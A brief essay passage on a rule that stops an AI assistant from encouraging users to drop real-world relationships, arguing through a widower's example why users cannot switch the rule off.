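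The rule on real-world ties does more than protect adults' judgment. It treats human company as worth preserving, and no user can switch it off. A widower might decide, after thinking it over, that he prefers evenings with a chatbot to evenings with his neighbours. He can still spend his evenings that way, because the rule restricts what the assistant does, not how long he talks to it. He can't have an assistant that encourages him to drop his neighbours, and he might fairly resent that loss. If OpenAI let him remove the rule, though, a user who was drifting away from friends without noticing could remove it just as easily, perhaps when only the chatbot seemed to understand.
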